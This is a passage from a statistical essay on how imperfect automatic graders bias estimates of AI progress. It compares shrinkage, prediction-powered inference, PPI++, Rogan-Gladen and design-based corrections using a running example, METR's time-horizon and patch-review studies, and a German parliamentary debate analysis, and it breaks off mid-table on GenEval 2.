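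These results are about the error of each average separately. Li and Ignatiadis treat the problems as random draws in no particular order, and their guarantee of good performance applies as the number of problems grows. A series of five releases is short, and its order matters. In the running example, their method with the best possible ω improves the individual estimates but worsens the estimate of the slope.

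| Estimate | Average squared error per release | Expected slope | Typical error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 51 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Human grades shrunk to a common mean | 46 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| Machine grades alone | 43 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Composite weighted by variance | 39 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Composite weighted by squared error | 18 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| Corrected estimate before shrinkage | 29 | 15 | 1.6 |
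| Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage | 17 | 13.2 | 2.1 |

The typical error in the last column is the square root of the slope's mean squared error, so it includes both bias and noise. Weighting by squared error reduces the average error of the five pass rates by almost two-thirds compared with human grades alone, but makes the slope slightly less accurate. The slope gets worse even though the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the grader's exact bias.

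This happens because squared error is calculated for each release separately, ignoring how the errors relate to each other. An estimate that is 3 points too high at A adds 9 to the total, whatever the error at E. But if A is 3 points too high and E is 3 points too low, both errors flatten the line. In a fitted slope, independent noise partly cancels, but errors that change steadily along the series add up. Shrinkage replaces some of the independent noise with these steadily changing errors, which usually makes the five pass rates more accurate but often makes the trend less accurate.

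Kubokawa and Strawderman (2013), in *Dominance properties of constrained Bayes and empirical Bayes estimators*, explain that shrinkage can give a smaller total error over three or more means than the direct estimates do, whatever the true values. For any one mean, no method is more accurate than the direct estimate in every case. A slope is also a single quantity, so the guarantee for the total does not extend to it.

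### Restoring the lost spread

The best estimate of a single true value is its average given the data, but a set of such estimates varies less than one should expect the true values to vary, because it leaves out the uncertainty that remains about each value. Louis proved this in 1984 for normally distributed data, and Ghosh extended it in 1992 to other distributions. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), a thesis on estimating many related quantities at once, describes both results. Direct estimates vary too much, because sampling noise adds to their spread, as *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) also describes for variances estimated from surveys.

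*Constrained empirical Bayes* is the usual remedy. It minimizes expected squared error among estimates that have the right average and overall spread. In the simplest case, with equal variances and a common mean, it stretches the shrunken estimates away from the mean. If ordinary shrinkage keeps a share *r* of each estimate's distance from the mean, the constrained version keeps the square root of *r*.

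In the running example, this remedy raises the share from 90% to 95% and the slope from 13.5 to 14.2. With 10 human grades per release, the slope rises from 10.3 to 12.4. The slope is still too low because, although the five estimates now vary by the right amount in total, some of the restored spread is noise.

A more direct solution is to constrain the slope itself. Kubokawa and Strawderman study estimates that must satisfy one or more linear conditions. Usually the condition is that the shrunken estimates for all areas add up to the survey's overall total, but their formula allows others. A least-squares slope is a linear combination of the five estimates, so the evaluator could require the composites to have the same average and slope as the human grades. If every release is given equal importance, the adjustment adds a straight line to the composites. The expected composites under squared-error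 weighting would change from 22.9, 38.2, 50, 61.8 and 77.1% to about 19.3, 36.4, 50, 63.6 and 80.7%.

This removes the damping completely, but the slope would have a standard error of 2.1, the same as with human grades alone. The machine grades would no longer make the slope more precise, though they would still make the estimates for individual releases more accurate.

### When is a damped slope closer to the truth?

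There is a good case for accepting some damping, because an unbiased slope from very few human grades can be too noisy to be useful, and a slightly flattened but stable one may usually be closer to the truth. In the running example, the slope from 8 human grades per release has a standard error of about 4.7, slightly more than the 4.5-point bias of the machine's slope, so the machine grades alone are slightly better. With 9 or more human grades per release, the human grades alone are better.

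The size of the real trend also matters, because damping lowers the slope in proportion to its size. If progress were only 5 points per release, the machine's slope would be 1.5 points too low. With 40 human grades per release and pass rates centred on 50%, the machine grades alone give the more accurate slope when the true slope is below about 8 points per release.

An evaluator can usually do better by combining the two slopes directly. If *b* is the bias of the machine's slope, *V* is now the variance of the human slope, and the machine's own variance is negligible, the human weight that minimises the slope's squared error is

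*b*² / (*b*² + *V*).

In the running example, the best weight is 20.25/(20.25 + 4.34), or about 82%. The expected slope is then 14.2, and its typical error falls from 2.1 to 1.9. With 8 human grades per release, the best weight is about 48%, and the typical error falls from 4.7 to 3.2. So shrinkage can help estimate a slope when human grades are very scarce, as long as the evaluator chooses the weights for the slope and not for the separate releases.

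Choosing the weight is difficult because *b* equals (1 − *d*) times the true slope, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. A rough guess might be good enough, but an evaluator who underestimates the grader's damping will give the machine grades too much weight.

The defence also gets weaker when an evaluator averages many trends. Suppose the average covers the slopes from 50 independent benchmarks like the running example. Averaging reduces the typical error of the human-only slope from 2.1 to about 0.3. But the combined slope with 82% human weight is about 0.8 points too low on every benchmark, and averaging does not reduce that bias. The combined slope is therefore clearly worse for the average, even though it was better for each benchmark. The same applies if later researchers combine many published trends that were each slightly damped for good reasons.

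### A penalty that made a trend steeper

Shrinkage does not always flatten a trend. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in the curves it uses to estimate time horizons. Each model's curve has one parameter for the horizon and another for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old procedure included a *regularization* penalty that grew as the steepness parameter moved away from zero. This is a form of shrinkage, and it made all the curves slightly too shallow.

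As with noisy task lengths, curves that are too shallow push the horizons of weak and strong models further apart. Suppose that one model succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks and another on 12%, and that their true horizons are 4 hours and 15 minutes. Each horizon is two doublings from one hour. If the penalty reduces the steepness of both curves by a fifth while the success rates at one hour stay the same, each estimated horizon is two and a half doublings from one hour, at about 5 hours 40 minutes and 11 minutes. The estimated gap between the models grows from 16-fold to 32-fold.

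METR found this pattern in its own data. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models, so the penalty had made the trend too steep. The effect was fairly small, because a 20% reduction is about a third of one doubling and the horizon has doubled many times over the series.

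METR also tried pulling each model's steepness parameter towards the average for all models, which is easier to justify than pulling it towards zero. Predictions for tasks outside the fitted data kept improving as the pull got stronger. The limiting version, in which every model has the same steepness, predicted unseen groups of tasks better than any other METR tried. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in that analysis, a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Better predictions of success on individual tasks do not guarantee a better trend, for the same reason that accurate pass rates do not guarantee an accurate slope. But the difference between 8 and 12 hours is larger than the effect of the original mistake, so the choice of which value to pull the parameters towards can matter more than whether to pull them at all.

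## How can a small human sample correct the machine grades?

A weighted average of human and machine grades keeps part of the machine's bias unless the human grades get all the weight. An evaluator can instead use the labelled sample to estimate the machine's error, and then remove that error from the machine's average. The best-known method of this kind is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). For the pass rate of one release, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, it is

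PPI estimate = machine average over all answers + average of (human grade − machine grade) over the labelled answers.

The second part is the *correction term*, which is the human pass rate minus the machine pass rate on the labelled answers. Suppose the machine passes 290 of release A's 1,000 answers, or 29%. Among the 40 labelled answers, people pass 9 and the machine passes 12. The correction term is (9 − 12)/40, or −7.5 percentage points, and the estimate is 29 − 7.5 = 21.5%.

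The estimate is unbiased if people grade a random sample. Let *H* be the average grade that people would give if they graded every answer, and let *M* be the machine's average over the same answers. The average of a random sample is right on average, so

expected correction term = *H* − *M*

expected PPI estimate = *M* + (*H* − *M*) = *H*.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the grader. Even if the grader tossed a coin for each answer, the corrected pass rate would be right on average, though its standard error at release A would be about 10 points.

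*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name, often shortened to PPI. The paper notes that for a simple average, PPI is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling, a field that has long used model predictions to make estimates from small samples more precise. Its contribution was a general recipe that also covers medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals valid for any machine-learning model. In one test, which estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms, treating the model's predictions as true labels gave an interval that missed the real share. PPI needed 189 human-labelled images to show that the share was above 20%, compared with 449 for human labels alone. *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) applied the same idea to evaluating AI models, including comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where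 people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

The gain is smaller in the running example. The standard error falls from 7.9 to 6.2 points at release C, but only from 6.3 to 6.0 at release A. Most of the remaining error comes from the correction term, and the size of that error depends on how often people and the machine disagree, which is 15% of the time at every release. At A, the human grades don't vary much because most answers are bad, so there is less error to remove.

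The human graders have to grade a random sample of the answers, or at least a sample whose selection the evaluator can account for. If they graded only the answers that were difficult for the machine to grade, the correction term would measure the machine's error on those answers and would probably be too large for the rest.

The basic method also assumes that nobody trained the grader on the sample of human grades. A grader fine-tuned on the 200 human grades would match those grades more closely than new ones, so the correction term would be too small. Holding back some of the human grades for the correction solves this, but leaves fewer for training. Zrnic and Candès developed a version that uses the same human grades for both purposes (*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). They found it consistently more powerful than splitting the grades, and its intervals varied less from one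 run to the next.

### Correcting the slope

A slope needs its own correction. In the linear-regression version of PPI from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, it is

PPI slope = slope of the machine grades + slope of (human grade − machine grade) on the labelled sample.

This works because a least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the grades, so the slope of the human grades equals the slope of the machine grades plus the slope of the gap (human minus machine). In the running example, the machine grades have a slope of 10.5. The gap rises from −9 points at A to +9 at E, a slope of 4.5, so the human grades have a slope of 15.

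An evaluator who calculates a single correction term from all 200 labelled answers gets a very different result.

| Release | Expected machine pass rate | Expected gap (human − machine) | After one pooled correction | After a separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | −9 points | 29% | 20% |
| B | 39.5% | −4.5 points | 39.5% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 60.5% | +4.5 points | 60.5% | 65% |
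| E | 71% | +9 points | 71% | 80% |
| Slope | 10.5 | +4.5 | 10.5 | 15 |

The pooled correction is zero on average here, and because the same number is added to all five releases, it doesn't change the slope. Its noise doesn't affect the slope either, so the slope after a pooled correction has a standard error of only about 0.5 and a 95% interval of roughly 9.6 to 11.4. This narrow interval excludes the true slope, even though the evaluator used human grades and a method proven to be unbiased.

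The proof is correct, but it shows only that the pooled estimate is unbiased for the pass rate over all 5,000 answers together, which is 50%. The estimate can still be biased for any single release or for the trend. Readers of "PPI-corrected" scores for a series of models therefore need to know whether the evaluators calculated a separate correction for each model.

Separate corrections make the slope estimate less precise. Its standard error is 1.9 points per release, only slightly below the 2.1 from human grades alone, so the 4,800 answers that only the machine graded add little precision.

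### The tuning weight λ

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, get more out of the same data by adding a tuning weight, λ. The estimate of an average becomes

human average on the labelled sample + λ × (machine average over all answers − machine average on the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 0 gives the average of the human grades alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI estimate. In the sample from release A, people passed 22.5% of the labelled answers. The machine passed 30% of those answers but 29% of the whole release, which suggests that the labelled answers were slightly better than the rest. The correction therefore lowers the human average to 21.5% if λ is 1 and to 22% if λ is 0.5.

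The bracket is zero on average because the labelled answers are a random sample and the same machine grades both sets. It stays zero on average when multiplied by any fixed λ, so a poor choice of λ makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In a composite estimate, however, changing the weight changes the bias.

The best λ is roughly the covariance between human and machine grades divided by the variance of the machine grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass/fail grades, apart from a small adjustment for sample size, the best λ is the share of machine-passed answers that are good minus the share of machine-failed answers that are good. At release A, 170 of the 290 answers that the machine passes are good (59%), as are 30 of the 710 that it fails (4%), so the best λ is about 0.54. At release C it is 0.70.

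With the best λ for each release, the standard error of the slope falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The previous section's "corrected estimate before shrinkage" was tuned this way. Tuning also protects against weak graders. If sensitivity and specificity were 80% instead of 85%, the original PPI estimate at release A would have a standard error of 6.8 points, which is larger than using the human grades alone would give.

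Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 machine predictions. The tuned estimate behaved like ordinary PPI when the predictions were very accurate and like the human labels alone when they were very noisy, and it clearly beat both when the noise was moderate. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used a tuned estimate to measure how many of the top four results of a product search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 machine-labelled ones, the standard error fell by about a fifth, from 4.45 to 3.50.

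### Estimating λ from few grades

Evaluators usually estimate λ from the labelled sample itself, and the simple proof then fails. Chen and colleagues point out that the corrected estimate is exactly unbiased only if λ is independent of the human grades. The guarantees for an estimated λ are asymptotic, meaning that they hold as the labelled sample grows but may be slightly off when it is small.

In the running example, a labelled sample from release A with unusually many machine passes tends to give a high estimate of λ, and it also makes the bracket negative. Downward adjustments therefore get more weight than upward ones, and with 40 labelled answers the estimate for A is about half a point too low on average. At E the effect is reversed and the estimate is too high, so the expected slope is about 15.3, which is slightly too steep. The error in the slope is small next to its standard error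 of 1.6, and the bias is inversely proportional to the number of labelled answers.

Very weak systems cause a bigger problem, as they also do for weights based on estimated variances. If the human graders pass none of the 40 labelled answers, the estimated λ is zero, and the formula gives a pass rate of 0% with an apparent standard error of zero.

An evaluator with so few grades could choose λ in advance. A fixed value of 0.6 for all five releases keeps the estimate unbiased and gives a standard error of 1.6, almost the same as the best λ for each release would give. The error changes slowly near the best λ, so a guess based on an earlier evaluation with the same grader would probably be good enough.

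### Dividing by the damping factor

The other family of corrections models the grader's mistakes directly. If sensitivity and specificity are known, the evaluator can solve the equation for the expected machine pass rate and recover the true one:

corrected pass rate = (machine pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen* correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. For release A it gives (0.29 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.14/0.70, or 20%. For release E it gives 0.56/0.70, or 80%.

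The denominator is the damping factor, so dividing the machine's slope by it gives the corrected slope, 10.5/0.7 = 15. The rest of the formula is not needed to correct a trend, because the 1 − specificity term shifts the levels without changing the slope.

A pooled labelled sample is enough here if the grader's error rates are the same for every release. The 200 labelled answers contain about 100 good and 100 bad ones, which give one estimate of sensitivity and one of specificity. Correcting the machine grades with these two estimates restores the slope to 15, whereas using the same 200 grades for one average correction left it at 10.5.

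Dividing by 0.7 also multiplies the standard error of the machine's slope by at least 1/0.7, or 1.43, raising it from about 0.5 to 0.7. This would be the only increase if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly. With 200 labelled answers, however, the estimated damping factor is uncertain by about 0.05, which adds roughly 1.1 points of uncertainty to the slope. The total standard error is about 1.3.

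| Method in the running example | Expected slope | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 15 | 2.1 |
| Machine grades plus one pooled correction term | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| PPI, separate correction terms | 15 | 1.9 |
| PPI++, separate correction terms, λ fixed at 0.6 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates estimated for each release | about 15 | 2.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one pair of error rates for all releases | about 15 | 1.3 |

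The two Rogan-Gladen rows differ only in how the evaluator estimates the error rates. At release A, the labelled sample has about 8 good answers, too few to estimate sensitivity usefully. The figure of 2.6 comes from the standard large-sample formula and is probably optimistic for samples this small.

Pooling the error rates gives the most precise unbiased slope in the table, but it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same across releases. If the grader became more lenient from one release to the next, pooling would not remove the bias, but PPI with separate corrections still would.

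### How the two families compare

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning studied these corrections for language-model judges. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen, while Chen and colleagues recommend tuned PPI.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Each simulation had 1,000 machine-graded answers and 200 labelled answers, half of them good and half bad. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%. At all but a few of these accuracies, the 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy.

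They then tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. Over 100 random splits, the correction moved the average bias in every model's win rate towards zero. The intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to detect many real differences between models.

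The correction can be less precise than using the same human grades alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a large labelled sample, Lee and colleagues derive the condition for an improvement:

*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ *q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)²,

where *p* is the true pass rate and *q* is the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The left side is never more than 0.25, so the judge has to be right more than about 85.4% of the time to help at any pass rate. The grader in the running example, at 85%, falls just short. For a single release, the correction would be slightly worse than the human grades alone even if the machine graded an unlimited number of answers. It helps with the slope only because the releases share their estimates of the error rates.

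Chen and colleagues compared the two families and proved that, in large samples, even untuned PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. This holds as long as both methods estimate one average from the same labelled sample. With pass/fail grades and the best λ, PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve without further assumptions.

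The simulations used 2,000 answers, with 1, 5 or 10% labelled by people. The true pass rate ranged from 10 to 90%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity were set to 60, 70 or 80%, and each combination was run 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. At that accuracy, the Rogan-Gladen method divides by a damping factor of 0.2, which multiplies every error by five, and a small labelled sample makes the factor itself very uncertain.

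They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, for three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 comparisons each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and people's votes were available for a random 10% of the comparisons, or fewer than 50 per pair. Across 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
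| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that is 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, gives almost no information about which model is better. The judges were poor at this task. Their estimated sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, so the damping factors were between 0.14 and 0.46. Without correction, the judge's intervals never contained the true win rate for some pairs.

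The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Lee and colleagues accept that PPI can have lower variance, but they prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the answers being scored, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts for later work. They describe the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable in the conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

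For a trend, the choice between PPI++ and pooled Rogan-Gladen depends mostly on whether the evaluator can pool labels across releases. If every release has a labelled sample and there is no reason to assume stable error rates, the results of Chen and colleagues apply to each release and PPI++ is the better choice. If the error rates are stable and the damping factor is not too small, pooled Rogan-Gladen can be more precise, as in the running example. With a damping factor near 0.14, pooled Rogan-Gladen would be hard to defend even if the error rates were stable.

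### Design-based supervised learning

The corrections so far assume pass/fail grades, or at least machine grades on the same scale as human ones. Many studies have several categories, or a machine score that relates irregularly to the human grade. Chen and colleagues show that the most precise correction first converts each machine grade into the human grade expected from it, then adds the usual correction term. When they simulated three machine categories whose true average scores were unevenly spaced, PPI and PPI++ still gave valid intervals, but estimating each category's average separately gave narrower ones.

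*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on a similar idea. It replaces every grade, human or machine, with a *pseudo-outcome*:

pseudo-outcome = prediction + (*G*/π) × (human grade − prediction).

*G* is 1 if people graded the answer and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that the evaluator would select that answer for human grading. The prediction comes from a model fitted to the human-graded answers, which estimates the human grade from the machine's grade and other known facts such as the date. *Cross-fitting* prevents an answer's human grade from influencing its own prediction. It splits the human-graded answers into several groups and predicts the grades in each group with a model fitted to the others.

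In the running example, π is 40/1,000, or 0.04. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the evaluator uses the machine grade itself as the prediction. If the machine passes an answer that people fail, the pseudo-outcome is 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. That makes no sense as a grade for one answer, but the average of release A's 1,000 pseudo-outcomes is exactly the PPI estimate, because each labelled answer represents 25 answers.

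A line fitted through all 5,000 pseudo-outcomes has an expected slope of 15. Each labelled answer's error counts at its own release, so the evaluator cannot accidentally apply one pooled correction. A poor prediction model makes the slope noisier without biasing it. DSL also allows people to grade some kinds of answers more often than others, as long as the evaluator knows each answer's probability of being graded. If people grade one in ten long answers and one in fifty short ones, the corrections for long answers are multiplied by 10 and those for short answers by 50.

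### A test on German parliamentary debates

The best direct test of how well such a correction recovers a trend comes from political science. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) examines how solidarity with migrants has changed in German politics since 1867. People had labelled 2,184 of its roughly 63,000 passages. The broad labels were solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed and none. The detailed labels divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four types each, depending on whether the speaker appealed to group membership, need, economic exchange or cultural difference.

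To test their method, they treated the trends in the 2,184 human-labelled passages as the truth. They kept about 20% of the human labels, an equal number (roughly 31) from each of 14 decades, and hid the rest. They then estimated each label's share in every decade and compared it with the share in the full set of human labels. They repeated this 300 times with different random samples.

The machine labels came from several language models. One version used "soft" labels from three open models. If two of them chose solidarity and one chose mixed, the passage counted as two-thirds solidarity and one-third mixed. In the table, correlation measures how closely an estimated series follows the ups and downs of the human one (1 is perfect). The error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points of a label's share.

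| Estimator | Broad labels: correlation | Broad labels: error | Detailed labels: correlation | Detailed labels: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 7.0 | 0.49 | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.88 | 6.8 | 0.49 | 9.8 |
| Majority vote of three models | 0.91 | 8.2 | 0.56 | 8.9 |
| Soft labels from three models | 0.88 | 7.7 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| DSL with gpt-oss-120B | 0.85 | 5.6 | 0.61 | 5.9 |
| DSL with soft labels | 0.90 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 4.0 |

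DSL with soft labels roughly halved the error for both sets of labels. It barely changed the correlation for the broad labels, and DSL with gpt-oss-120B alone slightly lowered that correlation. One would expect these results from a correction that removes consistent errors and adds some sampling noise.

The correlations cannot show whether a trend is damped. In the running example, the machine's expected pass rates have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true ones, although their slope is 30% too low. Their root mean squared error is 6.4 points, not far from the uncorrected errors for the broad labels in the table. A high correlation with an error of 7 or 8 points could therefore mean that the trend is flattened, or that the whole series is too high or too low. In the test by Kostikova and colleagues, DSL brought the series closer to the human one, but they do not report slopes, so it is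 unclear how much damping DSL removed.

The corrections for individual labels are easier to interpret. The models used "none" too often, especially for older speeches, in which speakers often expressed solidarity through legal arguments. DSL with soft labels reduced the error for this label from 12.4 to 4.4 points. The models also tended to classify appeals to need as appeals to group membership. The correction reduced the error for need-based solidarity from 21.9 to 7.3 points and restored it as the dominant type, as in the human labels. GPT-5 had matched human annotators about as well as they matched each other, so checking agreement would not have revealed how unreliable its detailed trends were.

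DSL did not help with the "mixed" label. The uncorrected soft labels already followed the human series fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 and an error of 2.4 points. After the correction, the error rose to 2.9 points, and the correlation varied widely from one random sample to the next.

Estimates for rare labels were also unstable. Cultural solidarity made up only 1.9% of passages, so a sample of 31 passages per decade would often contain none. DSL raised the label's average correlation from 0.04 to 0.56, but the standard deviation between samples was almost 0.2. An evaluator has only one sample, which could easily give a correlation well below the average.

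Rarity was only part of the problem. Group-based solidarity and group-based anti-solidarity were about equally common, at 12.5% and 13.4% of passages, but the share of solidarity changed only half as much over the decades, and its corrected correlation varied almost three times as much between samples. When a label's true share hardly changes, the noise from the correction can be as large as the trend.

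The test has two other limits. The human reference was uncertain, since the annotators agreed only moderately on the broad labels and less on the detailed ones. The main comparison also left out the simplest alternative, a trend estimated from the roughly 440 retained human labels alone. DSL clearly improved on the uncorrected machine labels, but without that comparison it is unclear how much the machine labels added to the human ones.

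## Do automatic graders flatten or steepen trends in practice?

A grader with constant error rates always flattens a trend in pass rates, but real error rates may not stay constant. Measuring the effect in practice requires human grades for several generations of systems on the same tasks that the automatic grader scored, and very few studies have collected them. In the two that come closest, automatic tests for software patches seem to have made progress look too fast, while an automatic grader for generated images made it look too slow.

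### Unit tests and maintainers

METR's March 2026 study of software patches compared maintainers' decisions with unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should), not with a learned grader.

The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They addressed 95 issues, about a fifth of SWE-bench Verified, in three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest.

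Two maintainers reviewed the scikit-learn patches, and one maintainer reviewed the patches for each of the other projects. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, as they would for a real contribution, and did not know whether a person or a model had written it. The 68% acceptance rate for human-written patches comes from 47 patches that METR mixed in with the AI-written ones. Of the 296 AI-written patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 were the small check on failing patches, all of which count as rejections in the main analysis.

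The table shows the gap between the tests and the maintainers, with standard errors in brackets. "Normalized" means METR divided the maintainers' merge rate by 68%.

| Version of the analysis | Test score minus merge rate (points) | Test trend minus merge trend (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, normalized | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Not normalized | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only, normalized | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
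| scikit-learn only, normalized | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, normalized | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, normalized | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in level is at least about four standard errors from zero in every row. The gap in trend is only 1.7 standard errors from zero in the main analysis, and its sign depends on the project.

The version with only state-of-the-art models leaves out only GPT-5. GPT-5 passed the tests almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 patches against 63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Because GPT-5 came late in the series, it lowered the recent end of the maintainers' trend line. Without it, the gap in trend falls by more than half. The standard error also more than doubles, which is more than one would expect from losing one model in five.

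The differences between projects are probably not all due to chance. The estimates for Sphinx and scikit-learn are 33.5 points a year apart, with a standard error of about 12.6. But one person reviewed all the Sphinx patches, so the difference could come from the project or from that maintainer's taste.

METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch succeeds if the maintainer judges it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The normalized gap in trend was again about 10 points a year. Converting the scores into time horizons gave a large gap in level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The conversion gave almost no information about the trend, because the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to +2 months.

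### Dividing by the human baseline

Normalization steepens the trend in maintainer merge rates. If maintainers accept only 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one, their merge rate is 0.68 times the true share of good patches, and its trend is damped by the same factor. Dividing by 0.68 removes that damping. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to people instead of a machine, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. Normalization leaves the test scores unchanged because all the human-written patches pass the tests.

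METR gives only the differences between the trends, but simple arithmetic recovers the trends themselves. If *T* is the slope of the test scores and *M* is the slope of the raw merge rate, then

*T* − *M* = 15.5

*T* − *M*/0.68 = 9.6.

The calculated slopes are roughly 28 points a year for the tests and 12.5 for the maintainers. The published pass counts for the five models also give a test slope of about 28. Normalization raises the maintainers' slope to 18.4. The tests therefore overstate the pace of improvement by a factor of about 2.2, or 1.5 after normalization.

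The better figure depends on why the maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. If they were inconsistent, and equally so with AI-written patches, dividing the merge rate by 68% is right. If the projects' standards had risen since the original merges, the rejections correctly applied the current standard, and the raw merge rate is closer to the target. METR favours the first explanation, at least for the last step before acceptance, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

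The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from 47 patches. Its standard error is almost 7 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The trend gap would be about 5 points a year if the true figure were 55%, and about 12.5 if it were 81%. METR's published standard errors leave this uncertainty out. Including it would raise the standard error of the trend gap only from 5.5 to about 5.8. The standard error of the level gap would rise more, from 2.7 to about 4.3, but the evidence for that gap would still be very strong.

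The assumption that maintainers never accept a bad patch matters less. Patches that fail the tests count as rejections anyway, so maintainers could wrongly accept only bad patches that passed. If they accepted 10% of those, their corrected slope would be about 16.8 instead of 18.4, and the gap in trend would be slightly larger.

### How a proxy can make progress look too fast

The tests could have produced this result without becoming any worse at predicting merges. Suppose that people in the running example would accept 80% of the answers that pass some automatic check, whichever release they come from, and none of the answers that fail it. Since the true pass rate is 20% for release A and 80% for release E, the check would have to pass 25% of A's answers and 100% of E's. Its pass rate would therefore rise by 18.75 points per release, compared with 15 for the true pass rate.

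The rule that constant error rates can only flatten a trend does not apply here, because the check's specificity varies. It fails 94% of A's bad answers and none of E's. The share of passing answers that people accept is constant instead.

METR's averages roughly fit this pattern. They imply that the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. If they had accepted the same share for every model, the raw merge rate would have risen by about 11 points a year, 17 fewer than the test score. The actual gap was 15.5 points. With normalization, the same calculation gives a gap of about 12 points, but the actual gap was 9.6. The acceptance rate for passing patches may therefore have risen slightly over the series, even though the tests overstated the trend.

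The method makes this outcome likely because it counts every failing patch as a rejection. The raw merge rate can therefore never be higher than the test score, and any steady rejection rate among passing patches makes the merge trend flatter. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the test score rose sharply, but so did the number of passing patches that maintainers rejected for not properly solving the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them but being rejected for poor code quality, and the merge rate hardly reflected this progress.

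The running example's usual grader could also produce a trend that is too steep. In the pooled labelled sample, 85% of the answers that it passes are good, as are 15% of those that it fails. If these two shares stayed the same in every release, instead of the sensitivity and specificity, the relation between the two pass rates would be

true pass rate = 15% + 0.7 × machine pass rate.

The machine pass rate would have to rise from about 7% at A to 93% at E, a slope of 21.4 points per release. The same pooled sample is therefore consistent with a machine slope of either 10.5 or 21.4 when the true slope is 15. These two cases are the label shift and covariate shift discussed earlier, applied to raw passes and fails instead of calibrated scores.

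### An image grader that flattened the trend

GenEval is a benchmark for systems that generate images from short prompts. An object detector looks for the requested objects, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, checks their colours. This method is much closer to a learned grader than unit tests are. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on all 553 images from each of eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority verdict counted.

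| Model | Automatic score | Human score | Automatic minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.3 |
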